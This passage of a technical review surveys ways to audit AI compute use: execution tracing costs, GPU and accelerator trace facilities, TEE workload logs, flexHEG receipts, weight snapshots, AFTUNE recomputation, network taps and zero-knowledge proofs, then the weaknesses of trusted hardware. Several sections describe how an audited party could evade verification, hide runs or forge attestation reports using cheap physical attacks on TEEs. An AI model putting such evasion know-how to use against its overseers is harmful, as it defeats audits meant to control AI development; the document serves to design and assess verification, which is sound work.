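Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overheads moderate and consider the function-level results suitable for small devices. ResNet-50, an image classifier, processed 82.1 queries a second with function-level tracing. YOLOv3-Tiny, which finds objects in images, processed only 0.22 a second with block-level tracing, or one query every four and a half seconds. A data centre with the same function-level slowdowns would need roughly two to seven times as many GPUs to do the same work, which makes continuous use very unlikely. The researchers say their approach also applies to servers, but they have not tested it on one.

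Most of the slowdown came from the tools that insert recording code into the running programs. WarpGuard uses DynamoRIO on the CPU and NVBit, a similar tool from NVIDIA, on the GPU. NVBit took 63.7 seconds to modify the GPU kernels of one SPECaccel program that normally finishes in 0.56 seconds. Trace size is also a problem. Another program produced 2.52 billion GPU entries, or about 40 gigabytes at 16 bytes each.

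Some software tracing is faster but serves narrower purposes. *XTRACE* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) inserts recording instructions into finished GPU code and uses registers that the code leaves idle. The researchers tested it on kernels from language models and other AI systems, using NVIDIA's H100 and B300 and AMD's MI300X. Recording the time at the start and end of each processing stage slowed the kernels by less than 3 per cent, and recording every memory access slowed them by 0.7 to 5.4 per cent.

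These results suggest that slowdowns as large as WarpGuard's can be avoided, but engineers use XTRACE to find delays in their own code, so it does not have to withstand a dishonest owner. Its standard probes also do not record every branch, and each thread's buffer overwrites its oldest entries when full.

Huang and colleagues also show that tracing can change the program being traced. Tools that add probes before compilation interfere with the compiler's optimisations. One of them, Neutrino, changed between 54 and 92 per cent of the original instructions in the traced parts of the kernels. Such a tool therefore traces a program noticeably different from the one that normally runs. XTRACE left 94 to 98 per cent of the instructions unchanged, and the rest were branches whose destination addresses had to change.

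### Hardware tracing on accelerators

Lindenmeier and colleagues write in one passage that they know of no public GPU equivalent to Intel PT, but elsewhere they limit this statement to NVIDIA's GPUs. The narrower version is more accurate, because AMD offers a public facility that comes close.

AMD's *Using thread trace* describes a hardware feature that records the "exact thread or wave execution path" (a wave is AMD's counterpart to a warp). It works on the data-centre Instinct MI200, MI300 and MI350 series and on several lines of Radeon graphics processors. According to AMD's *Visualize and analyze GPU thread trace data*, the standard profiling tool has included the trace decoder since version 7.13 of ROCm, AMD's GPU software.

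AMD's thread trace covers far less of the processor than Intel PT can. An AMD GPU is divided into shader engines, each made up of smaller compute units, and the trace follows instructions on only one compute unit per shader engine. On an MI300X, that is at most 32 of 304 compute units. AMD's *ROCprof Trace Decoder and thread trace APIs* recommends tracing only one shader engine at a time to avoid losing data, which reduces coverage to a single compute unit. If an application launches the same GPU kernel repeatedly, the profiling tool traces only the first launch unless the user asks for more.

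The remaining difficulties resemble those of Intel PT. The hardware tends to produce gigabytes of trace per second, while the decoder processes megabytes per second. The decoder reports when data is missing, and it needs the GPU code to work out which path the execution took. A company could use this tracing to show an auditor samples of a GPU kernel's execution, but not a complete record of a model's run.

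Amazon's AI accelerators, Trainium and Inferentia, are another partial exception, although they are not GPUs. AWS's *Neuron Profiler User Guide* says that dedicated circuitry on the chips records the instructions that each part executes, typically with "near zero overhead", though AWS gives no measurements. The guide's capture command runs a compiled model to profile it, so the result is not necessarily a record of what the model did for customers. The profile also lists the model's weight arrays by name, size and shape. This list could reveal a model with a different structure, but it does not identify the values in the arrays.

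NVIDIA's public tools provide good launch records but no complete branch trace. CUPTI, its interface for profiling tools, reports GPU kernels and memory copies with their times. NVIDIA says CUPTI can also identify which CUDA graph a kernel came from and the kernel's position in that graph. With these records, an auditor could see the individual kernels in a graph replay that appears on the host as a single launch.

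Starting with the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA GPUs include hardware that records when each kernel runs. NVIDIA expects it to add minimal overhead and give more accurate times than the earlier software method. According to the notes for a later release, CUDA 13.5, the hardware method also covers work inside CUDA graphs. It does not record the path that execution takes through each kernel.

CUPTI can also count branches and sample the instructions that warps have reached, at intervals from 32 to about 2.1 billion processor cycles, but neither the counts nor the samples are enough to rebuild an execution path. CUPTI does not guarantee the order of launch records in the buffer, and it may drop some if the profiling program supplies too little space.

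AMD, AWS and NVIDIA all present these facilities as aids to performance work, in which the operator chooses what to record.

Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest replacing software tracing on the host with Intel PT or Arm's CoreSight, and cite overheads below 5 per cent. One of their two sources is the paper on GRIFFIN, which slowed the SPEC programs by less than 5 per cent only when it recorded traces without checking them. The other concerns embedded devices. The figure is therefore plausible for collecting a host trace, though neither source tested a host that feeds GPUs.

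Hardware tracing on the host would remove only the CPU part of WarpGuard's slowdown. For the GPU, Lindenmeier and colleagues propose that future chips either compute a hash of the execution path internally or write the visited addresses directly to protected CPU memory.

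## Records proposed for external audit of AI runs

Researchers studying how to audit AI runs have mostly proposed recording things such as the weights, the values passed between a model's layers, the traffic on network cables or the amount of arithmetic done, rather than branches. With several of these records, an auditor can tell two sets of weights apart, which is usually not possible with a branch trace.

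### What auditors want to settle

Baker and colleagues split the auditor's job into two parts. One is to check the uses of AI chips that a company has declared, including whether its models and their outputs came about as it claims. The other is to check that there were no undeclared uses, in known data centres or hidden ones. Five questions cover most of this:

- Which model produced a given answer?
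- Was a run training or inference? Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the example of a developer that claims to use 80 per cent of its computing for inference while the whole data centre works on one training run.
- How much computing went into a model? The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.
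- Did the required safeguards run, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests?
- Did the company leave anything out?

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that enforcing this threshold depends on the developer's own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, adds that such thresholds ignore computation during inference.

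A record of one run contains nothing about other runs, so an auditor cannot use it to check whether the company has disclosed all its work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting for this purpose. The company supplies records of all its work, and the auditor compares the total FLOP with what the chips could have done in that time. If the records account for 70 per cent of the capacity, the auditor needs evidence that the chips were idle for the rest. This works only if the auditor knows about every chip.

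### Records that the machine signs

Baker and colleagues consider using security features built into AI chips to log traces of the chips' activity. This would produce a hardware-backed workload certificate, a signed statement of the code, model and data that a run used. In principle, the certificate could answer the first three questions, and Baker and colleagues expect this approach to give the clearest view of how a company uses its chips. But they list its central step as an unsolved problem. Even with trustworthy system software that can access GPU kernels and memory, someone must still work out what code ran and where the model and data were, and the company may have tried to disguise them.

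Petrie and Aarne describe a simpler record that relies on existing TEEs. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing versions of it in 2025. In EQTY Lab's approach:

1. Keys held in the CPU and GPU hardware sign a record of the software that the machine loads at the start. They also sign a temporary session key.
2. The session key signs any code or data that the machine loads later for training.
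3. The company gives the auditor detailed logs of the software and data, and the auditor checks them against the signatures.

This goes further than ordinary load-time attestation because it covers what the machine loads during the run. An auditor could identify the weights from their digest and read the code to see whether it trains a model or serves one. The log could also show that the company loaded a safety filter, but the auditor would have to determine from the code whether every request went through it. EVOLVE's signed reports come closer to showing what ran, but only for small models on a CPU.

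A TEE log cannot show that nothing else happened, because, as Petrie and Aarne note, a developer can use different software without logging. They also report that in April 2025 NVIDIA's early version of confidential computing worked on only one server at a time, while large training runs need many. They consider TEE logs quick to deploy and perhaps good enough for regulation within one country, where a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the logging.

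Petrie and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), new hardware for agreements between states. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor", whose design anyone could inspect. The processor would handle the data going in and out of the chip and issue signed receipts for the work done. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts into a broader statement, for example that training a model used fewer than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing how the company trained the model.

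Adding up FLOP across many chips can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip passed on a single running total, B would report 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again, and the count would come to 5,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a table with a separate entry for every chip and sends the table along with the data. The receiving processor compares that table with its own and keeps the higher of the two figures for each chip. A's table then contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. A table for a million sources would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips in a large cluster exchange.

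A developer could still try to hide earlier work by importing its results, for instance by labelling half-trained weights as training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could inspect incoming data, or that the hardware could delay it. If the hardware stopped every run at 10²⁶ FLOP and held incoming data for three months, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the nine delays between them would add more than two years.

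Recording every operation would take much more space. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a chip runs 10 GPU kernels a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe, so 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte of log every second. Ten kernels a second looks far too low for language-model inference. In the earlier Qwen-2.5-7B example, a generation step took about 15 milliseconds and needed far more than ten kernels. Even ten per step would come to more than 600 a second, and 100,000 chips would then produce over 60 gigabytes of log every second.

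Receipts could also show that a company deployed a model with particular safeguards. But Petrie and colleagues concede that some claims, such as that a model is safe, may be too vague for a processor to check automatically. People would then have to examine the detailed receipts, reducing the developer's privacy.

No complete flexHEG exists, although one prototype measures power use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with a built-in flexHEG would displace older chips in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. Hardware added to existing chips could arrive sooner but would be easier to disconnect.

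### Checking a record by repeating part of the work

A signature shows which device produced a record, but the auditor still has to trust that device. Alternatively, the company can commit to its results as it goes along by giving the auditor hashes of them, and the auditor can then repeat a random part of the computation. If the company invented a result in that part, the repeated result will not match.

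Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of such records for training. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a portion of the weights. Firmware would interrupt each chip at random moments, copy its weights to storage and record their hash. The random timing would prevent the owner from swapping in false weights just beforehand. The owner would also keep a transcript of the training, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. An inspector would later select chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcript of the training behind each one. The inspector and the owner would then check, without repeating the whole run, that the training described in the transcript produces those weights.

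The number of chips to inspect follows from a short calculation. Let r be the share of the owner's chips that took part in a forbidden run, f the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day, and t the number of days between rounds of inspection. The probability that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence is

```
q = r × (1 − e^(−f × t))
```

If n inspections are independent, the probability that they all miss is (1 − q)ⁿ. An inspector who wants to catch the run with probability p therefore needs

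```
n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)
```

In one of Shavit's examples, an owner has 100,000 H100 chips and uses about 314 of them for a year on a run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so after 30 days it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one. Inspecting a randomly chosen chip then has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a snapshot from the run, and about 770 inspections a year are needed for a 90 per cent chance of catching it. For ten million somewhat faster chips worldwide, Shavit estimated that a run of the same size would require 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

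These snapshots identify the weights directly, and the transcript would reveal the data and the amount of computing. But the scheme requires firmware that can find the weights in memory, and different programs store them in different places. Shavit also found no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. The proposal therefore exempts some chips from monitoring and provides no evidence about what they did.

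Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built and tested a system called AFTUNE that applies the same principle to both inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It is meant for a client who uses a provider's secret model and cannot inspect the weights. It works as follows:

1. Before agreeing any contract, the provider publishes a hash of the original model's weights.
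2. The provider divides the model's layers into groups. For training, it also divides the run into groups of steps. Each combination of the two is a block.
3. During the run, the GPU hashes the values that pass between blocks. In training, it also hashes the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. The provider sends the hashes to the client and stores the values.
4. Once it has all the hashes, the client chooses which blocks to check.
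5. A CPU TEE on the provider's side loads one of those blocks, compares the stored values with their hashes, repeats the calculation and checks that the result agrees within a small tolerance.

For example, if a model has eight layers in four blocks of two, the provider answers a request and commits to the input, the values after layers 2, 4 and 6, and the output. If the client picks the third block, the TEE takes the values after layer 4, applies the declared weights of layers 5 and 6, and compares the result with the committed values after layer 6. The check fails if the provider used a smaller model, or the same model with substantially different weights in those two layers, but passes if the provider altered only layers 1 and 2.

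The chance of catching a provider therefore depends on how widely it cheated. If it falsified 100 of 1,000 blocks and the client checks ten at random, the chance that none of the ten is falsified is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Jin and colleagues calculated that, for Llama-3.1-8B, checking 5 per cent of blocks would give a 99.3 per cent chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. If the provider instead altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step, even checking half the blocks would give only a 50 to 75 per cent chance, depending on the size of the blocks.

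Larger blocks added less time and storage in tests on two language models, but they take longer to check.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Added training time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage per 2,048 training samples | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Added inference time | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage per inference request | 0.8–3.8 MB | 0.9–3.2 MB |
| Time to check one block of a request | 6–13 seconds | 18–27 seconds |

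Storage is the larger burden in training. At the lowest rate for the smaller model, a million training samples would take about 64 terabytes. Inference needs far less storage, but AFTUNE treats each request as a single step. A language model usually generates an answer over many steps, so a long answer could take considerably more storage to record.

The table may also understate the time added to inference. AI companies often run models with 16-bit numbers, whose rounding errors vary between machines. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, these errors were large enough to hide deliberate tampering during inference, and they recommend at least 32-bit numbers. But their experiments used bfloat16 by default, so the figures may leave out the extra time a slower format would take.

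AFTUNE is good evidence that recomputation can identify which weights produced an answer, with tolerable overhead. It is less suited to auditing a company that trains its own model. In Jin and colleagues' setting, the client supplies the training data and so knows what the run should have used, but an auditor of such a company starts without that knowledge. AFTUNE also cannot detect a run for which the provider sent no hashes.

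### Records from the network cables

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes collecting evidence outside the machines that do the work. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. It is written for rival states that do not trust each other's chips.

The design relies on network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable. The taps surround a group of AI servers, and the rules allow those servers to communicate with the outside only through the tapped cables.

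1. Each tap hashes the traffic without interpreting it and sends the hashes to both the prover and the verifier.
2. The prover keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each part of it was.
3. The verifier later challenges a random selection of hashes.
4. The prover feeds the matching traffic, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, into an isolated set of computers in its own data centre.
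5. At least three computer systems, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, each repeat the work. They release a verdict only if they agree.

Because the systems repeat the computation with the declared weights, they could detect a retrained model as well as a smaller one. They could also run software that checks the model's answers for forbidden uses. Cankaya wants the repeated computation to match exactly, so that tampering can't be hidden in rounding errors. An exact match requires a record of the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among the chips and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes during inference, so the prover would need to log one extra integer per step.

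Taps can also provide evidence about undeclared work, which is unusual. If the company must explain everything that leaves the servers, it can't easily send out the results of a secret run. It is unclear how practical this requirement is, because the cables also carry logins, file transfers and other traffic that has little to do with the model. A company might also try to send results by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit such hidden channels to less than a kilobit per second, but not to eliminate them.

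For inference, a tapped group could be a few hundred chips. Training would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the much faster links between chips, which are harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues list analyzing that traffic as an unsolved problem, because the verifier would have to show that the cluster ran only the declared work.

Cankaya's design does not need any digital chip that both sides trust, but it relies heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would have to watch the equipment, and both sides would have to inspect the optical parts that copy and direct the signals. The paper's target cost for the system is less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 per cent, but nobody has measured the cost of a complete system.

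Some components already exist. Stock exchanges use taps to record network traffic for regulators, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 such devices in Frankfurt. Other parts still need work, including a device that strips hidden messages from network traffic and has its rules fixed in circuitry. The two sides would also need an agreed way to tell cheating from a technical fault, since either could cause a mismatch.

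### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that a computation gave a particular result without revealing its private inputs. For an AI model, the company first publishes a hash of the weights. It can then prove that those weights produce a given answer to a given request. The auditor has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not the company's hardware. If the hash is of the model that evaluators tested, this would establish very firmly whether the model could have produced the answer.

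The obstacle is the cost of making the proof. Jin and colleagues put the overhead of leading systems at thousands of times the cost of ordinary inference. The published figures that Cankaya and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite include:

| System | What it proves | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | Inference with an 81-million-parameter model | About an hour |
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
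| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to a 13-billion-parameter model | About 250 seconds on an A100 |

Proving every request is therefore infeasible, but proving a sample may be feasible. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 additional GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none of the proofs failed, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules.

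At 17 billion requests a day, 0.028 per cent is almost five million requests. Sampling of this kind would expose a company that routinely served the wrong model, but would probably miss one that did so for a few selected customers. The calculation assumes a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya estimates that each proof would cost ten times as much for a model 100 times larger, but this estimate extends a trend that zkLLM demonstrated only on much smaller models.

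Current proof systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they use whole numbers, while GPUs use floating-point numbers and round at each step. An auditor can allow for a small difference in a single answer, but differences can build up over many training steps, so an auditor of training would want a proof of the actual arithmetic.

Baker and colleagues estimate that zero-knowledge methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite this estimate and argue that a different design could add only 2 to 10 per cent to the developer's cost. The developer would train normally, publish hashes of intermediate results and prove only the parts that an auditor selected. For each selected calculation, the auditor would check a random set of output values. If 1 per cent of the values were wrong, the probability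 that a check of 4,605 values would miss all the wrong ones is about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or one in 10²⁰.

A developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place, so the auditor would also need outside evidence. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore propose also recording traffic between servers, either with the auditor's own taps or with network cards that can attest to their software.

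The paper's overhead estimate of 2 to 10 per cent is for a model with 405 billion parameters. Most of that overhead comes from making the GPUs give exactly repeatable results, which added 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Those percentages may not hold for larger runs. The paper gives an overhead of 23 to 82 per cent for one important part of the training calculation, rising with the length of the text. Another common way of dividing a model between chips would lose 64 to 89 per cent of its communication speed with current settings for repeatable results, and the estimate excludes that loss.

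The plan covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Both are increasingly important for frontier systems, so even a working version would leave out much of what an auditor wants to examine.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, but they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is to prove the backward pass of training for a model with at least a million parameters, and failure would force them to redesign the method. They say nobody has done this, presumably meaning with the GPU's actual arithmetic, since they also describe earlier systems that prove this step for larger models using whole-number arithmetic.

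### What providers can offer now

Commercial products already contain some of the necessary parts. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI inference, using evidence from four providers. Fifteen have a technical basis that at least one major provider uses in production. The rating covers only whether that basis is available, not whether the mechanism would satisfy an auditor. It also involves some judgement. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five and rated the other two slightly less favourably.

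Ansari finds that this readiness holds when the company running the model cooperates and its users have low or medium capability. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state-level operator that wants to deceive the verifier. An ordinary company has fewer resources than a state, but the count of 15 is still weak evidence of how many mechanisms would work in an audit of an uncooperative company.

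Baker and colleagues also expect that technical methods could be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. They consider staff interviews and whistleblower protections much closer to ready, though how well these would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

### How branch traces compare

A host branch trace is most useful for auditing safeguards. If the company runs a filter on the CPU, the trace can show that the program entered the filter and whether it then reached the code for refusing a request. AFTUNE would miss such a filter because it repeats only the calculations in the model's layers. But the branch trace would not reveal that somebody had weakened the filter by changing its data, such as a list of banned topics.

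A host trace should usually distinguish training from inference as well, but it gives only indirect evidence of the amount of computing and no evidence about machines the company does not trace. It is weakest at identifying the model, where recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs are strongest.

The costs in the table are not directly comparable. Some are measurements on small systems, while others are estimates or targets.

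| Record | What it captures | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host branch trace (Intel PT) | The path through CPU code, without data | The processor, and the operating system that controls tracing | About 5% slowdown for recording alone on processor-heavy tests; no measurement on a GPU host | Available on many Intel servers, but no published audit system for data-centre AI |
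| TEE workload log | The software and data that the machine loads | The CPU and GPU makers, and the security of the TEE | Petrie and Aarne give no figure | Early products in 2025 |
| FlexHEG receipts | Data in and out of the chip, and the FLOP performed | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Rough design goal of 1–2% in typical use | Design, with a prototype that measures power |
| Weight snapshots | Hashes of weights at random moments, backed by a training transcript | The chip's firmware, with physical inspections to detect tampering | Depends on how often chips save snapshots | Proposal from 2023 |
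| AFTUNE | Values between layers, and weights during training | A CPU TEE, and the secrecy of the client's choice of blocks | 11–36% more training time and 4–15% more inference time on two language models | Working research system |
| Network taps | Hashes of all traffic in and out of a group of servers | Physical security, inspectable optical parts and each side's own computers | Target below 10% of hardware cost | Working draft; some parts commercially available |
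| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Proof that committed weights give a certain answer | The mathematics and the checking program | About 13 minutes per pass for a 13-billion-parameter model | Research systems |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Proofs of selected training steps | The mathematics, the checking program and an outside record of network traffic | Estimated 2–10% for the developer | Design with 13 open problems |

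## What trust in the hardware must assume

An auditor who relies on a host branch trace has to make five assumptions about the hardware and the people who control it:

- Whoever configures the tracing is honest.
- The processor's design and firmware are sound.
- Its keys stay secret while the audited party holds the machine.
- The factory built the chip as designed, and both sides accept its maker.
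- The auditor knows about every chip that matters.

Evidence against some of these assumptions has grown quickly since 2025, as researchers have found cheap ways to defeat trusted execution environments (TEEs). How much each assumption matters depends on who is being audited. A firm that cooperates with a domestic regulator is subject to courts, and its staff and business partners may disclose what they know. A state that has signed an agreement with a rival can pressure courts, staff and business partners within its own territory.

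### Who controls the recording

Software controls Intel PT, including its filters and where its packets go, through registers in the processor. Only privileged software can write to these registers, namely the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). A company chooses all three on its own servers.

A hypervisor has the most control over what a trace records. According to Intel, it can trace only the host or only a virtual machine. When it traces only a virtual machine, it can also remove every sign of virtualization from the packets. Someone reading that trace might believe it covered the whole computer.

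A hypervisor sometimes has to write packets itself. If it intercepts a program's change to the CR3 register, the processor does not produce the usual packet. Intel advises the hypervisor to write the missing packet into the virtual machine's buffer, because a decoder could otherwise fail to follow the trace. If the hypervisor gives the virtual machine an altered clock, it may also need to change the trace's time stamps. Both practices help an honest user, but the packets carry no signature, so an auditor could not tell which ones came from the processor. Nor could the auditor treat a packet written by software as proof of tampering.

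Some code never appears in an ordinary trace at all:

| Code that runs | What Intel PT records |
|---|---|
| An ordinary program | Its branches, if privileged software has switched tracing on |
| An ordinary virtual machine | Whatever the hypervisor chooses to trace |
| A production SGX enclave | No branches, but timing packets can continue |
| An SGX enclave in debug mode | Its branches, as for an ordinary program |
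| A virtual machine protected by TDX | Nothing for the host; the virtual machine can trace itself if the host agreed to this when creating it |
| System management mode, a highly privileged mode used by firmware | Nothing in a trace set up outside that mode, except that tracing stopped and resumed |
| An authenticated code module, which is signed code that runs in a protected area of the processor | Nothing, and no packet to show that tracing stopped |

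In most of these cases, the trace shows where the gap is. Intel says that a processor entering a production enclave writes a packet to mark the end of branch tracing, if it was recording at the time. For authenticated code modules, however, Intel says the processor disables the packets "silently". These modules mostly run while a machine sets up its secure features, so unmarked gaps should be rare, but they can occur even on a machine that no one has tampered with.

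Tracing can still be useful to an outside auditor. The difficulty is not inherent in tracing, since RAP-Track reserves control of the tracing units for protected software on small Arm devices. On an Intel server, load-time attestation could identify the operating system and hypervisor, and the auditor could read their code to find out how they configure Intel PT. The auditor would then be trusting that software instead of the company's word, but would still have no evidence of what happened to it after loading. A cooperative firm could probably accept such an examination, but a rival state might not, because it would have to open the software that runs its data centres to a foreign inspector.

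### Protection that hides the trace

A TEE is a possible remedy because it keeps the owner's software away from the program under examination. In Intel TDX, signed Intel firmware called the TDX module stands between the hypervisor and each protected virtual machine, or guest. Intel (2025) specifies that a guest may use Intel PT only if the hypervisor allows it when creating the guest. Otherwise, any attempt by the guest to use the tracing registers causes an error. If Intel PT is allowed, the guest controls the registers, and the TDX module saves and clears their contents whenever the guest stops running, so the hypervisor can neither read nor change the guest's settings. Intel also advises against placing the trace buffer in memory that the host can read.

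Therefore, nobody outside the guest can record its branches. This restriction is deliberate, because branches can reveal data. For example, the path a carelessly written encryption program takes might reveal parts of a secret key. Intel is cautious even with much cruder measurements. One TDX option lets the processor profile a guest to help with scheduling. Because this could leak information indirectly, the guest's attestation report shows whether the option is on.

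This protection conflicts with what an auditor needs. The TEE must hide the execution path from the host to keep the guest's secrets, but the auditor wants someone other than the audited company to record that path. If the host cannot record it, the guest has to, and the company supplies the guest's software. Attestation shows only which software the guest started with, so the auditor must trust that nothing later diverted the tracing code, even though tracing was meant to detect such diversions.

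That argument is only partly circular. A guest's operating-system kernel may be sound even when a program running on it is not, and the kernel's record of the program would then be useful. The host could still interfere from outside. With the older Branch Trace Store, an interrupt tells the guest that its buffer is full. Intel warns that these interrupts may be late, false or missing, because an untrusted hypervisor delivers them. Intel PT's buffer interrupts probably have the same weakness, and a guest that misses one could lose part of its trace.

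Intel TDX has a debug mode in which the hypervisor can read and change a guest's memory and registers. Intel calls such a guest "by nature, untrusted", and the guest's attestation report shows that debug mode is on. Similarly, an SGX enclave produces a normal branch trace only in a debug mode with weaker protection. In both designs, making the program visible to the host removes protection that the evidence needs to be credible. TDX will matter more in future because Intel plans to phase out SGX after its Diamond Rapids generation of Xeon processors, according to *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware).

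Intel's specification permits TDX guests to use Intel PT, but a working server may not offer the feature. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, appears not to let TDX guests use it. While developers were preparing KVM for TDX, Hunter (2024) pointed out that the TDX module resets the tracing registers after a guest runs and that KVM could not restore the host's settings. In a later message, Hunter added that the TDX module does not check the list of Intel PT capabilities the hypervisor presents to the guest, so a wrong list could cause errors. The developers agreed to disable the feature for the time being.

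No later change seems to have reversed that decision. A KVM change by Yang (2025) is consistent with it, leaving Intel PT off the list of processor state that KVM can switch automatically between host and guest. Linux's perf tool already manages the same registers, and automatic switching would overwrite perf's settings.

Tracing works little better inside ordinary virtual machines. Christopherson (2024) proposed disabling KVM's support for it because of "myriad bugs", some of which crashed the virtual machine while others endangered the host. In the accompanying letter, Christopherson inferred from the state of the code that hardly anybody used it. The source code of Kivity and Kamay's *Kernel-based Virtual Machine driver for Linux* still labelled this mode "BROKEN" in mid-2026. KVM can still trace the host and its ordinary virtual machines together, but the host then controls the tracing.

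Developers could fix all of this, and a cloud company with its own hypervisor may already have done so. But the lack of users is itself a reason for caution. Users tend to find the faults in a widely used feature, whereas an auditor who relied on Intel PT inside a protected guest would be among the first to depend on it.

### Flaws in the design and firmware

A signed report from a TDX guest is trustworthy only if the processor, the TDX module and the component that signs the report all work correctly. These three form the core of the trusted computing base, and Intel's specification includes the notice that "no product or component can be absolutely secure".

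Google's security engineers have reviewed TDX twice with Intel. Their first review, published in 2023, confirmed ten security flaws, which Intel fixed before the processors went into general production. The second, published in early 2026, examined version 1.5, whose new features include moving a running guest from one machine to another. It found five vulnerabilities, which Intel fixed, and a few dozen lesser bugs and weaknesses. The most serious vulnerability let a dishonest host switch a guest into debug mode during a move and so read everything in it. Intel's specification forbids moving a guest in debug mode, but the flaw let the host bypass that rule.

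These reviews are evidence in favour of TDX, because few security products receive such close attention from an outside company with something to lose. They also show that new features bring new flaws. Verifiers have some protection, because TDX attestation includes security version numbers, so a verifier can reject a machine that lacks the latest fixes.

Recent attacks on AMD's counterpart, SEV-SNP, show what can happen when a flaw stays undiscovered for longer. The three below need no physical tampering:

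- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the extraction of a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The processor derives its attestation key from this secret.
- *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious hypervisor can read and change a guest's memory, or forge valid attestation reports.
- *SKYFALL* recovers data from protected guests, and also from the processor's internal code and from system management mode. AMD has registered the flaw as CVE-2026-40671.

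The attacks do not directly affect branch traces, because AMD's processors have no equivalent of Intel PT. They are still relevant to other records that depend on a TEE, such as signed workload logs, and to how far this kind of product should be trusted. A forged report does more damage to an audit than leaked data does, because an auditor who accepts it learns nothing about what ran.

Updates are the usual remedy, and they work well for most flaws. The Milan result is an exception because the secret is built into the chip. New firmware may fix the flaw, but anyone who already has the secret could presumably still sign a report claiming that the machine has the latest firmware, as the paper's title implies.

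A cloud customer mainly needs today's server to be safe, but an auditor may need to rely in December on a report signed in March. If somebody discloses a security flaw in June, the March report loses much of its value, even if every machine received the fix within a week, because the audited party might have known of the flaw earlier. A regulator can ask a cooperative firm for other evidence about those months, but a rival state would have little reason to supply any.

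### Keys in the owner's building

The audited company often keeps the processor, and the attestation key inside it, in its own building. Since 2025, several teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat its TEE using cheap equipment. The attacks below all use a device fitted between the processor and its memory. DDR5 is the memory in current servers, and DDR4 is the previous generation.

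| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Exposed protected data |
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Extracted keys, in some cases attestation keys from fully updated machines |
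| DDRop (2026) | $159 in parts | Intel TDX and SGX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, read protected memory and forged an attestation report |

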